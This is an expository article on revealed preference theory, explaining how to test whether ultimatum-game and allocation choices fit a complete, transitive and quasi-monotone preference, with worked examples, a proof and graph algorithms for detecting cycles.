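# Testing whether binary choices fit a complete, transitive and quasi-monotone preference

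## What the test decides and the ideas it uses

In economics, revealed preference theory infers preferences from choices. An observer records what someone picked and what else was on offer, then asks whether a single, stable ranking of the options could account for the whole record. One such test applies to a series of choices, each between two options. It decides whether one complete, transitive and quasi-monotone preference could lie behind every choice. A preference is quasi-monotone if the person never objects to a change that harms nobody and raises their own payoff at least as much as anyone else's. Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, worked out the test for people who accept or reject offers of money.

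Suppose Ana receives offers to split sums of money with a stranger. Each offer is an allocation, a pair of payoffs with Ana's first, so (5, 10) gives her 5 dollars and the stranger 10. Both get these amounts if she accepts the offer and nothing, (0, 0), if she rejects it. Ana accepts (18, 18), (8, 14) and (5, 10) but rejects (6, 30).

A simple rule fits all four of Ana's answers, even though she took 5 dollars and turned down 6. She might value an offer at her own dollars minus half of whatever the stranger gets beyond her share. By that rule, (5, 10) is worth 2.5 to her and (6, 30) is worth −6, so she would rather get nothing than accept the second offer.

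Ana then gets a fifth offer, (10, 14), and rejects it. It would have given the stranger the same amount as (8, 14), which she accepted, and given her 2 dollars more. Her rejection doesn't fit the half-the-gap rule, which values (10, 14) at 8, but another rule might fit all her choices. The test determines whether any such rule exists, without anyone having to guess a formula. The result depends on what the observer assumes about Ana, and assuming only that she has a consistent ranking rules nothing out.

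### The ultimatum game

Ana is playing one of the two roles in the ultimatum game. Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) first studied this game in the laboratory, in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the division takes effect; otherwise both players get nothing.

*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several meta-analyses of how people play the game. Proposers offer 41.5% of the sum on average, the average responder's minimum is 27.1%, and responders reject 16% of offers. If both players cared only about their own money, the responder would accept any positive amount, and the proposer, foreseeing this, would offer the smallest one. Many responders instead give up money to refuse a division they dislike, so they don't simply want as much money as possible. It remains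 open whether some less selfish preference describes them correctly, or whether no stable preference does.

Castillo and colleagues varied both the proposer's starting sum and the rate at which money transferred to the responder. In one game the proposer started with 24 dollars, and each dollar given up became three for the responder. The possible offers, written with the responder's payoff first, ran from (3, 23) to (69, 1). Each subject played nine such games in both roles. As responders, subjects answered all 13 possible offers in a game before they knew which one the proposer had made. This procedure, called the strategy method, gives 117 answers per person, where ordinary play would give nine.

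The responder's role suits a test of preferences because the responder knows exactly what outcome each answer will produce. What a proposer gets from offering a stingy division depends on whether the responder accepts it, so a proposer's choice reflects beliefs as well as preferences. Castillo and colleagues therefore needed a separate argument, with assumptions about those beliefs, to test proposers.

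### Preferences

A preference, in this theory, is always a comparison. The statement "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" invites the question "to what?", as Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, points out. The basic comparison is "at least as good as", written ⪰, and the other two comparisons follow from it:

- x ≻ y, strict preference, means that x ⪰ y holds and y ⪰ x does not. By the half-the-gap rule, Ana strictly prefers (8, 14), worth 5 to her, to (5, 10), worth 2.5.
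- x ∼ y, indifference, means that x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x both hold. By the same rule, Ana is indifferent between (10, 10) and (12, 16), since each is worth 10.

A preference is complete if, for any two options x and y, x ⪰ y or y ⪰ x, or both. Border gives the example of family relations. "Was born no later than" is complete because, of any two relatives, at least one was born no later than the other, while "is a sibling of" is incomplete because many pairs of relatives are not siblings. Someone with complete preferences can be indifferent between two options but cannot lack a view on how they compare. Border describes a person who must choose between a holiday in Cork and one in Ayr and has no feeling that relates the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a harder case, in which a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would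 be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Completeness is a less demanding assumption when the options are modest sums of money.

A preference is transitive if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z imply x ⪰ z. For example, "is an ancestor of" is transitive, unlike "is the mother of". The usual argument that preferences ought to be transitive is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less.

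People can violate transitivity for understandable reasons. In a line of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. A drinker may therefore be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. This is why transitivity is part of the hypothesis being tested rather than an assumption about the subject.

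### From choices to a revealed relation

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists define preference through choice, without reference to mental states. Few economists went that far, but they kept the working principle that if someone took x when y was available, that person considers x at least as good as y. An observer can then check the person's choices for contradictions. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) lists the standard conditions that rule these out, which differ in the length of the contradictions they cover and in how they treat ties. Samuelson's weak axiom forbids two different bundles of goods from each being revealed preferred to the other. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) extends the ban to chains of any length. Hal Varian's generalised axiom, GARP (1982), allows cycles made up entirely of ties and forbids only those with at least one strict step.

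A shopper's purchases can produce a violation. Suppose apples cost 2 dollars each and loaves 1 dollar, and a shopper buys four apples and one loaf for 9 dollars. One apple and four loaves would have cost 6 dollars, so the shopper has revealed a strict preference for the first basket. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one apple and four loaves for 9 dollars, when the old basket would have cost 6. Each basket is now revealed strictly preferred to the other, which is inconsistent with any preference. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, as described in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), shows that if a finite record of prices and purchases has no such cycles, and so satisfies GARP, some continuous and increasing utility function explains every purchase in it.

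Afriat's result needs prices and budgets. Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, allowed any collection of options and menus. He also interpreted choices more strictly. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) compare the two interpretations in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Afriat's requires the chosen option to be among the best on the menu, while Richter's requires the chosen options to be exactly the best ones, so every unchosen option is strictly worse.

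For choices between two options the difference is large. On the weaker reading, Ana's rejection of (6, 30) shows only that (0, 0) ⪰ (6, 30). Someone who finds all options equally good would satisfy that comparison and every other one like it, and so, as Nishimura and colleagues note, total indifference explains any record whatever. Castillo and colleagues take the stricter reading. Each choice enters the revealed relation, R, as a strict comparison with the chosen option on top:

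- Ana accepts (8, 14), so (8, 14) R (0, 0).
- Ana rejects (6, 30), so (0, 0) R (6, 30).

*Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) uses the same convention for laboratory choices from pairs. If a person is indifferent and picks arbitrarily, the convention records a strict preference in R, so a later arbitrary pick in the other direction can look like a contradiction.

### Why transitivity alone excludes nothing

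The strict reading rules out total indifference, so transitivity now restricts pairwise choices in general. Border gives the smallest example, in which a person picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. No transitive preference produces these choices because they form a cycle.

Accept-or-reject choices cannot form a cycle. If each of Ana's options is a dot, and an arrow runs from each option she chose to the one she refused, then every arrow has (0, 0) at one end, because (0, 0) is on every menu. Each offer has only one arrow, which leaves the offer if she accepted it and arrives at it if she rejected it. A cycle would have to both arrive at and leave some offer, which would take two arrows. A responder who faces a series of distinct offers therefore "can never violate GARP", in the words of Castillo and colleagues.

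Building the preference directly shows the same thing. Every offer that Ana accepted goes in a top tier, (0, 0) in the middle, and every other offer at the bottom, with indifference inside each tier. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it agrees with all her answers, whatever they were. With n distinct offers, all 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers therefore pass, including any produced by flipping a coin. More data of the same kind will not help, since each new offer adds one new dot and one new arrow.

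The word "distinct" matters because repeated offers can produce a contradiction. In the trial reported in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, each responder answered an offer of 5 dollars out of 10 twice. Anyone who accepted it once and rejected it once would have revealed (5, 5) ≻ (0, 0) ≻ (5, 5), a contradiction on the strict reading. But repeating an offer can only reveal inconsistent answers to that offer. It cannot make Ana's answer to (8, 14) contradict her answer to (10, 14), because R contains no comparison between those two offers.

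The missing comparison has to come from an assumption. Suppose that (10, 14) is at least as good for Ana as (8, 14), on the ground that she gains and the stranger loses nothing. Her answers then close into a circle:

(10, 14) ⪰ (8, 14) ≻ (0, 0) ≻ (10, 14)

The two strict steps come from her own choices, and the weak step comes from the assumption. Nishimura and colleagues treat the general case, in which the observer requires the preference to respect a given dominance order, a list of comparisons that everyone supposedly agrees on. For instance, in choices between lotteries, the order might rank one lottery above another if the first gives a better chance of reaching every prize level.

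The observer must choose how much to assume about what people want. If the observer assumes that Ana likes more money for anybody, then she should never reject an offer that gives both players something, and the ordinary behaviour of responders would count as a contradiction. Quasi-monotonicity assumes less and leaves room for her to reject such offers (6, 30). It still excludes some consistent preferences. Border imagines a person who dreads odd numbers and so prefers 2 dollars to 1,001. That person has a complete and transitive ranking but could fail the test as a responder. So when a record fails, the person may still have a stable ranking that the assumption about what people want excludes.

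### The steps of the test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Record the choices. Each answer becomes one strict comparison in R.
2. Choose a dominance order, D, which lists the comparisons that any admissible preference must contain. For a quasi-monotone preference, x D y holds when nobody gets less in x than in y and the chooser's gain is at least as large as anyone else's.
3. Close the relation. Put R and D together and add every comparison that follows from a chain of given ones. The result is the transitive closure, T.
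4. Look for cycles. A violation is a chain of revealed and dominance comparisons that returns to its start and contains at least one revealed strict step.
5. Interpret the result. If there is no violation the answer is yes, and a suitable preference exists, by a theorem on extending incomplete relations whose general form Quah and Tang credit to Kotaro Suzumura (1976). If there is a violation the answer is no, and the choices in the cycle are the ones that conflict.

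Ana's five answers fail the test. Her rejection of (10, 14) conflicts with her acceptance of (8, 14). It also conflicts with her acceptance of (5, 10), since moving from (5, 10) to (10, 14) gives her 5 dollars more and the stranger only 4. The other four answers pass, and the half-the-gap rule is one preference that fits them. Ana would also accept (18, 18), (8, 14) and (5, 10) and reject (6, 30) if she subtracted any other fraction of the gap greater than 1/4 and less than 1.

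## Choosing the dominance order: what quasi-monotonicity requires

Ana's rejection of (10, 14) counts against her only because of an assumed comparison, that (10, 14) is at least as good for her as (8, 14). The dominance order D is the full list of such comparisons. For two people, with the chooser's payoff first, (a, b) D (a′, b′) holds when

a ≥ a′, b ≥ b′ and a − a′ ≥ b − b′.

Let a be the chooser's payoff and b the other person's. D ranks (a, b) above (a′, b′) exactly when moving from (a′, b′) to (a, b) makes neither person lose and the chooser gains at least as much as the other person. The condition a ≥ a′ is redundant, because the other person's gain is at least zero and the chooser's gain is at least as large. D therefore ranks one allocation above another exactly when neither the other person's payoff, b, nor the chooser's lead, a − b, is lower. The lead is negative when the chooser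 is behind.

For n people, with i as the chooser, x D y holds when every other person j has xⱼ ≥ yⱼ and xᵢ − yᵢ ≥ xⱼ − yⱼ. The chooser must gain at least as much as each other person, but need not gain as much as the others combined. In a group of four, for example, giving everyone 1 dollar more qualifies, even though the other three gain 3 dollars in total.

D has four properties that the test relies on or that help in applying it:

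- It is reflexive. Between x and itself all gains are zero, so x D x.
- It is transitive. If x D y and y D z, each person's gain from z to x is the sum of the gains on the two steps. Nobody loses on either step and the chooser gains at least as much as anyone else on both, so the same holds for the sums.
- Adding the same amounts to both allocations changes nothing, even if the chooser's amount differs from the other person's, because all the gains stay as they were.
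- Two different allocations never tie. If x D y and y D x, nobody gains or loses between them, so x = y.

Under the third property, D does not depend on how unequal the amounts already are. Since (10, 14) D (8, 14), we also have (10, 114) D (8, 114). Ana must therefore not object to getting 2 extra dollars even when the stranger has over 100 dollars more than she does.

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change D either, so the observer can count in dollars or cents. Rescaling only one person's payoffs does change it. A gain of 5 for Ana and 4 for the stranger satisfies D, but if the observer counted each of the stranger's dollars double, the gains would be 5 and 8, which don't satisfy it. D therefore needs a common measure, which money provides. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) study people who consume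 several goods and care about each other's well-being. They point out that economists have no theory for comparing one person's well-being with another's.

### The 45-degree line

On a graph with the other person's payoff on the horizontal axis and the chooser's on the vertical axis, the allocations that D ranks above a starting point fill a wedge. One edge runs straight up from the starting point, the other runs up and to the right at 45 degrees, and the wedge includes both edges. Starting from (0, 0), the wedge contains every offer that gives the chooser at least as much as the other person, so a quasi-monotone preference ranks an equal split at least as high as nothing for both.

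Ordinary monotonicity is a stronger assumption because it requires x ⪰ y whenever nobody gets less in x than in y. This widens the wedge to the whole quarter of the plane above and to the right of y. When y is (0, 0), that quarter contains every possible offer, so ordinary monotonicity rules out rejections. D excludes the half of the quarter in which the other person gains more than the chooser.

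Ana's five offers and (0, 0) make up the six allocations in her record, which form 15 pairs. Monotonicity ranks 12 of these pairs and D ranks six. For example, D does not rank (5, 10) against (8, 14), because moving from the first to the second gives Ana 3 dollars more and the stranger 4 dollars more. Ana may prefer either one and still be quasi-monotone.

Some evidence supports the stronger assumption, but it may not apply to responders. Benjamin (2013), in *Distributional Preferences, Reciprocity-Like Behavior, and Efficiency in Bilateral Exchange*, reviews experiments in which adults make simple decisions about how to allocate money, and reports that in almost all of these experiments most people's preferences are monotone. But nobody in them has treated the decider well or badly beforehand. According to Benjamin, people who defend models with an aversion to being behind mostly defend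 them as a tractable stand-in for reciprocity by someone who moves second, as a responder does. Someone who is glad to see others gain when allocating money could still refuse (6, 30) from a proposer who kept 30.

Using D also doesn't require choosing between theories of fairness that experiments have challenged. In *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, Cox and Sadiraj (2005) gave both members of each pair 10 dollars and let one of them pass money to the other, tripling every dollar passed. Of 30 subjects, 19 passed something on, for instance choosing (9, 13) over (10, 10). A person who dislikes inequality would not do that. D doesn't rank these two allocations, because moving from either one to the other makes one person worse off. The choices of the 19 who gave and the 11 who kept everything are therefore all compatible with D.

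In another of their experiments, one person in a group of four chose one of three rows of payoffs. The chooser's own payoff and the lowest payoff were the same in every row, but the total differed. Only five of 33 subjects chose the row with the largest total. Another five chose a row that gave some of the others less, and nobody more, than another row did. These last five choices contradict monotonicity on the strict reading of choices, but they don't contradict D, because switching to the better row would not have raised the chooser's own payoff. Because D allows such choices, it can't detect inconsistent generosity on its own.

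The 45-degree boundary is one of many an observer could choose, since the chooser's gain could be required to be at least λ times the other person's for any λ ≥ 0. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary monotonicity, λ = 1 gives D, and larger values give narrower wedges that approach the vertical line, where only the chooser gains. Ana's rejection of (10, 14) conflicts with her acceptance of (8, 14) for every λ, because the stranger's gain is zero. The conflict with (5, 10) disappears once λ exceeds 1.25, because moving from there to (10, 14) gives her 5 more and the stranger 4 more.

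### Which models of fairness and spite are quasi-monotone

Any move inside the wedge combines two simpler moves, raising both payoffs by the same amount and raising the chooser's payoff alone. Going from (5, 10) to (10, 14), for example, adds 4 to both payoffs and then 1 to Ana's. A utility function for two people is therefore quasi-monotone if and only if neither simpler move ever lowers it, so the common models are quick to check.

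**Inequity aversion.** Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose the utility

U = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0),

where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead, with β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. Ana's half-the-gap rule is the case α = 1/2, β = 0. Raising both payoffs by a dollar leaves the gap alone and so raises U by exactly 1. An extra dollar for the chooser alone raises U by 1 + α when the chooser is behind and by 1 − β when ahead. The only condition is thus β ≤ 1, and Fehr and Schmidt already assume slightly more than that. Their reason is that someone with β = 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce their own lead, which they find very implausible. With n people they divide the two penalties by n − 1, and the condition stays the same, because the worst case is a chooser who is ahead of everyone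 and gains alone.

They set no upper limit on α. A person with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar if that costs the other person at least 1.25 dollars. In general, the other person's loss must be at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is always more than 1. So however large α is, a person who is behind never gives up a dollar to reduce the other person's payoff by only a dollar, as the 45-degree edge of the wedge requires.

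**Concern for the total and for the worst-off.** The model that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed, in the form that Cox and Sadiraj give, is

u = (1 − γ)·own + γ·[δ·(lowest payoff) + (1 − δ)·(total payoff)],

with γ between 0 and 1 and δ strictly between them. Nothing in this formula falls when somebody gains, so the preference is monotone and therefore quasi-monotone. For the same reason the formula can't explain a single rejection of a positive offer. With γ = δ = 1/2, the offer (6, 30) is worth 13.5, against zero for turning it down. Charness and Rabin handle reciprocity by adding further terms.

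Benjamin treats inequity aversion and Charness and Rabin's model as members of one family. The chooser puts a weight w on the other person's payoff and 1 − w on their own, and w takes one value when the chooser is behind and another when ahead. An extra dollar for each person raises utility by 1, and an extra dollar for the chooser alone raises it by 1 − w, so the family is quasi-monotone as long as neither weight exceeds 1. Inequity aversion makes w negative when the chooser is behind, while Charness and Rabin argue for positive weights in both positions.

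**Spite.** Suppose that utility is own − k·other, whoever is ahead. An extra dollar for the chooser alone always raises utility, but a dollar for both changes it by 1 − k, so the preference is quasi-monotone only if k ≤ 1. Dufwenberg and colleagues use k = 2 in an example they call the "Hateful Society". A responder with these preferences values (10, 10) at −10, rejects it and so fails the test. By contrast, when the chooser is behind, inequity aversion ranks allocations in the same way as spite with k = α/(1 + α), which is 0.8 for α = 4 and stays below 1 however strong the aversion.

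**Concern for relative standing.** Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, start from the premise that people care about their own payoff and about how it compares with what others get. Castillo and colleagues list this model among those that fit quasi-monotonicity, and use the following version of it:

u = own − |own/(own + other) − 1/2|,

with u(0, 0) = 0. Raising both payoffs equally moves the chooser's share towards one half, or leaves it there, so u rises. Raising the chooser's payoff alone can lower u, however. At (0.1, 0.1) the share is exactly one half and u = 0.1. At (0.2, 0.1) the share is 2/3, so u = 0.2 − 1/6 ≈ 0.03. The chooser has gained 10 cents, the other person has lost nothing, and utility has dropped by about two thirds. This version is not quasi-monotone.

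The failure occurs only at small stakes. When the chooser is ahead, u changes at the rate 1 − other/(own + other)² as the chooser's payoff rises, and this can be negative only if the two payoffs add up to less than 50 cents. Every offer in the experiment by Castillo and colleagues divides at least 12 dollars, so the failure would not occur there for a responder with exactly this utility. But the limit depends on how much the person cares about shares. If the second term is multiplied by 40, the limit rises from 50 cents to 20 dollars, and (7, 6) is then worth about 5.5, less than (6, 6), which is worth 6.

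Measuring standing in dollars avoids the difficulty. Dufwenberg and colleagues write the model as own − β·|own − average|, with 0 ≤ β < 1. If the chooser alone gets an extra dollar, the distance from the average grows by less than a dollar, so utility rises whatever the stakes.

In a footnote, Castillo and colleagues use the share version to show that inequality aversion can conflict with convexity, a separate condition on preferences. They report u(2, 1) = 5/6 and u(0.2, 0.1) = −4/60, so a responder would accept the first offer and reject the second. The correct values are 11/6 and 1/30, and the responder accepts both. The printed values belong to (1, 2) and (0.1, 0.2), so the example works if the two payoffs in each offer are swapped. As printed, the responder would reject an offer of 20 cents for herself and 10 for the other player, which quasi-monotonicity forbids.

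### Why a weaker condition would not do

Economists who study efficiency have proposed conditions weaker than D. Benjamin calls a preference joint-monotonic if, from any allocation, some arbitrarily small change gives both people more and makes the chooser strictly better off. *Social Preferences and the Efficiency of Bilateral Exchange*, the earlier version of that paper, notes that nearly all existing models of altruism and fairness satisfy this condition. Spite also satisfies it for any value of k. For example, with k = 2, giving the chooser 9 cents and the other person 1 cent raises the chooser's utility by 7 cents.

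A group satisfies the social monotonicity of Dufwenberg and colleagues if any increase in resources can be shared out so that everyone is strictly better off. The Hateful Society fails this condition even though each member is joint-monotonic. If the two members gain g and h, their utilities change by g − 2h and h − 2g. These changes add up to −(g + h), so they can't both be positive. Leaving everyone with nothing is then Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody becoming worse off. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that social monotonicity rules out such cases, because every Pareto-efficient allocation is then also efficient when only people's own consumption counts. The theorem shows only that the condition is sufficient for this result, although Castillo and colleagues describe it as necessary for efficiency.

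Castillo and colleagues also say that quasi-monotonicity implies both conditions. This is true of strict quasi-monotonicity, which requires x ≻ y whenever x D y and the two allocations differ, but not of weak quasi-monotonicity, which requires only x ⪰ y. If everyone in a group has a strictly quasi-monotone preference, splitting any extra money equally makes them all better off. But a person who is indifferent between all allocations satisfies the weak version, and no change makes that person better off.

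Neither of the two efficiency conditions could replace D in the test. D specifies every pair that it ranks, whereas joint monotonicity guarantees only that Ana prefers some allocation near (8, 14) to (8, 14) itself, without identifying which one. Joint monotonicity therefore adds no particular comparison to the revealed relation R, and her rejection of (10, 14) could not contradict that condition.

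### Where strictness has to come in

If a choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the refused one, total indifference fits any record of choices. Adding D doesn't change this if its comparisons are also weak, because total indifference satisfies all of them. The test can reject a record only if the choices, D's comparisons or both imply strict preference.

| Choices | D | Ana's answers imply | Can a record refute it? |
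|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | (10, 14) ⪰ (8, 14) ⪰ (0, 0) ⪰ (10, 14) | No |
| Strict | Weak | (10, 14) ⪰ (8, 14) ≻ (0, 0) ≻ (10, 14) | Yes |
| Weak | Strict | (10, 14) ≻ (8, 14) ⪰ (0, 0) ⪰ (10, 14) | Yes |
| Strict | Strict | (10, 14) ≻ (8, 14) ≻ (0, 0) ≻ (10, 14) | Yes |

For responders, Castillo and colleagues look for a preference that keeps every revealed comparison strict but may turn a comparison in D into a tie. Freer and Martinelli (2018), in *A Functional Approach to Revealed Preference*, instead require the preference to keep the dominance order's strict comparisons strict. They remark that otherwise any finite set of choices could be rationalised. Castillo and colleagues do something similar for proposers, whom they assume to be strictly quasi-monotone because they test them with GARP, which allows ties.

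If choices are strict, making D strict too doesn't change any test result. D never ties two different allocations, so D comparisons alone can't form a cycle between different allocations. Any such cycle must include a choice, which is already strict, so the cycle is a contradiction whether or not D is strict.

Combining weak choices with a strict D can change the verdict only when a contradiction comes from choices alone. A responder who accepts an offer once and rejects it once is inconsistent on the strict reading, but on the weak one may be indifferent between that offer and (0, 0). Likewise, a cycle of choices among options that D doesn't rank is inconsistent on the strict reading, but may reflect indifference on the weak one. If a responder faces each offer only once, every contradiction contains a comparison from D between two different allocations, so exactly the same records fail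 under all three refutable combinations.

Strict choices with a weak D and weak choices with a strict D can reject the same record for different reasons. A responder with k = 1 cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, and is therefore indifferent between (10, 10) and (0, 0). Suppose this person decides by coin toss and rejects (10, 10). With strict choices and a weak D, the preference is admissible, but the record fails because the coin toss is read as a strict preference. With weak choices and a strict D, the record fails because the preference is inadmissible. If both were read weakly, every record would pass, including this one.

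## Building the closure and looking for cycles

Ana always chooses between an offer and (0, 0), but the test works for any record of choices between two allocations. Suppose Ben divides money between himself and a stranger by making two choices:

- He takes (5, 5) and refuses (8, 2).
- He takes (7, 2) and refuses (6, 6).

When Ben takes (5, 5), he gives up 3 dollars so that the stranger gets 3 more, but when he takes (7, 2), he keeps 1 extra dollar and the stranger gets 4 less. These choices seem inconsistent, but transitivity alone doesn't rule them out. No option appears in both menus, so the two comparisons in R don't form a chain.

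The dominance order joins them. Moving from (7, 2) to (8, 2) gives Ben a dollar and costs the stranger nothing, so (8, 2) D (7, 2). Moving from (5, 5) to (6, 6) gives each of them a dollar, so (6, 6) D (5, 5). Together with the choices, these comparisons make a circle:

(5, 5) ≻ (8, 2) ⪰ (7, 2) ≻ (6, 6) ⪰ (5, 5)

No complete, transitive and quasi-monotone preference fits both choices.

Of the four possible pairs of choices, only Ben's produces a cycle. If he took (8, 2) over (5, 5) and still took (7, 2) over (6, 6), he could simply want as much money as possible. If he kept to (5, 5) but took (6, 6) over (7, 2), he could be averse to inequality. Fehr and Schmidt's formula with β = 0.6 fits those choices, since it gives (6, 6) a value of 6, (5, 5) a value of 5, (8, 2) a value of 4.4 and (7, 2) a value of 4. If he changed both choices, the formula would fit with β = 0.4.

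### Closing both relations together

The comparisons form a graph. Each option in the record is a node, and an arrow runs from x to y if the person chose x over y or if x D y. In the transitive closure T(R ∪ D), written T, x T y holds whenever a chain of arrows leads from x to y. For each choice of x over y, the test checks that y T x does not hold.

Castillo and colleagues state this condition as a requirement that T(R ∪ D) extend R. T contains every comparison in R by construction, so the only question is whether it keeps the strict ones strict. Freer and Martinelli prove that a larger relation extends a smaller one exactly when it reverses none of the smaller one's strict comparisons. In Ben's case, T ranks (8, 2) above (5, 5) by way of (7, 2) and (6, 6), which reverses his choice of (5, 5).

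D must be added to R before the closure is taken. Suppose an observer closes R alone and then adds D. Closing R adds nothing, because Ben's two choices share no option. Adding D then gives four comparisons between different options, none of which reverses another, so the observer would wrongly conclude that Ben passes the test. The comparison that shows he fails takes a step in D, then a revealed step, then another step in D, and only the closure of the combined relation contains such mixed chains.

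The shortcut would have detected the violation in Ana's choices. The closure of her choices alone ranks (8, 14) above (10, 14) through (0, 0), and D contains the reverse ranking. The shortcut works for her because any violation in an accept-or-reject record can be reduced to a cycle with a single D step, whereas Ben's cycle needs two D steps.

Comparing choices two at a time is not enough either. Suppose Cara makes three choices:

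- (10, 10) over (16, 4)
- (15, 4) over (13, 8)
- (12, 8) over (11, 11)

Any two of these are compatible. All three together give

(10, 10) ≻ (16, 4) ⪰ (15, 4) ≻ (13, 8) ⪰ (12, 8) ≻ (11, 11) ⪰ (10, 10).

Dziewulski and colleagues report that, in budget data with only two goods, if no two purchases contradict each other, then there are no contradictions involving three or more purchases. This result does not carry over to choices between two allocations, even though an allocation also consists of two numbers, because such a choice reveals much less than a choice from a whole budget line.

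### Why unobserved options can be left out

D ranks infinitely many allocations that nobody offered Ben. For example, (6, 6) D (5.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 5.5) D (5, 5). A quasi-monotone preference has to respect these comparisons too. The following lemma shows that a chain through unobserved options can't produce a violation that the graph misses.

**Lemma.** Let x and y be options in the record. If a chain of R and D comparisons leads from x to y, possibly through allocations outside the record, then there is such a chain that uses only options in the record.

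*Proof.* Suppose the chain passes through an allocation s that is not in the record, arriving from r and going on to t. Every revealed comparison has a chosen option at one end and a refused option at the other, and both are in the record. Neither of the steps at s can therefore be a revealed one, so r D s and s D t. D is transitive, which gives r D t, so s can be dropped and the two steps replaced by one. The chain is finite, and each deletion removes one unobserved allocation, so repeating this leaves a chain that uses only options in the record. ∎

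A violation always includes a choice of some x over some y and a chain from y back to x. Both ends of that chain are in the record, so the lemma applies to it. In the example, the detour through (5.5, 5.5) merges into the single step (6, 6) D (5, 5), which is already in Ben's graph.

Nishimura and colleagues use the same merging in a more general setting. Merging also limits how long a chain needs to be. After merging, no two D steps are adjacent. If a chain uses the same choice twice, everything between the two uses can be cut. With m different choices, a chain therefore never needs more than m revealed steps and m + 1 D steps.

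The lemma would fail if D were not transitive, which can happen when an observer lists plausible comparisons by hand. If the list includes only equal gains for both people and gains for the chooser alone, the move from (5, 10) to (10, 14) has to pass through an allocation Ana never saw, such as (9, 14). A graph of only her observed options would then have no arrow from (10, 14) to (5, 10), and the test would miss one of the conflicts in her record. Taking the transitive closure of the list over all allocations before building the graph fixes this, and in this case the closure is D.

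### The algorithm and its cost

Suppose the record contains m choices among k different options. Since each choice involves two options, k is at most 2m.

1. List the k options, and keep the list of choices as well.
2. Draw up a table with a row and a column for each option. Mark the entry in row x and column y if the person chose x over y or if x D y. With two people, checking D takes two comparisons, one of the other person's payoffs and one of the chooser's leads.
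3. Take each option v in turn. Wherever the table has marks for both x → v and v → y, mark x → y too. This is Warshall's method, and the finished table is T.
4. For each choice of x over y, look up the entry y → x. A mark there is a violation.

Warshall's method needs only one pass through the options. After each step, the table marks every pair connected by a chain whose intermediate options have all been handled. When the method handles an option v, any newly allowed chain passes through v, and needs to do so only once. The chain therefore splits into a part leading to v and a part leading from v. The table already has marks for both parts, so the method can mark the pair that the whole chain connects. After the last option, the table marks every pair connected by a chain.

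For Ben, leaving out the comparison of each option with itself, the table fills up like this:

| Option handled | Comparisons added |
|---|---|
| None yet | (5, 5) → (8, 2); (8, 2) → (7, 2); (7, 2) → (6, 6); (6, 6) → (5, 5) |
| (5, 5) | (6, 6) → (8, 2) |
| (8, 2) | (5, 5) → (7, 2); (6, 6) → (7, 2) |
| (7, 2) | (5, 5) → (6, 6); (8, 2) → (6, 6) |
| (6, 6) | (8, 2) → (5, 5); (7, 2) → (5, 5); (7, 2) → (8, 2) |

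The mark for (6, 6) → (7, 2) reverses his choice of (7, 2), and the mark for (8, 2) → (5, 5) reverses his choice of (5, 5).

The method takes about k³ steps. The 117 offers in the experiment by Castillo and colleagues, together with (0, 0), make at most 118 options and so take about 1.6 million steps, which a computer completes almost at once. For budget data, the function described in R Documentation's *checkGarp* closes the revealed relation with the closely related Floyd–Warshall algorithm.

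A quicker method is to sort the options into strongly connected components instead of building the closure. Two options belong to the same component if each can be reached from the other by following arrows. An arrow from x to y is part of a cycle exactly when some chain leads back from y to x, so that x and y share a component. The record contains a violation exactly when the two options in some choice are in the same component.

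A standard depth-first search finds the components in time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of arrows, which is at most of order k². In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma likewise give an algorithm that tests GARP in quadratic time. They also prove that no algorithm for such axioms can run faster than order n log n, where n is the number of observations.

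For one person the difference hardly matters, since components take about 118² (14,000) steps and Warshall's method about 118³ (1.6 million). It matters more in simulations. Castillo and colleagues generated 50,000 artificial responders to see how often random answers fail, and testing them all would take roughly 700 million steps with components and 82 billion with Warshall's method. The D comparisons depend only on the offers, so the program can compute them once and reuse them for everybody.

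Components also show where the violations in a record are. In Ana's graph, (0, 0), (5, 10), (8, 14) and (10, 14) form one component. No edge leads into (18, 18) or out of (6, 30), so each is its own component, and her answers to those two offers are not involved in any violation. If she had accepted (10, 14), the large component would split into single nodes. If she had instead rejected (8, 14), the conflict between (5, 10) and (10, 14) would remain.

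Because D never ties two different allocations, every component with more than one option contains a choice. A record therefore passes exactly when each option is its own component, in which case the options can be written in a single line with every arrow pointing forwards. If Ben had taken (6, 6) over (7, 2), one such line would be (6, 6), (5, 5), (8, 2), (7, 2). Anyone can confirm a pass by checking the arrows against the line, or a failure by following the cycle. The line ranks only the options in the record, but by the extension theorem the ranking extends to every other allocation.

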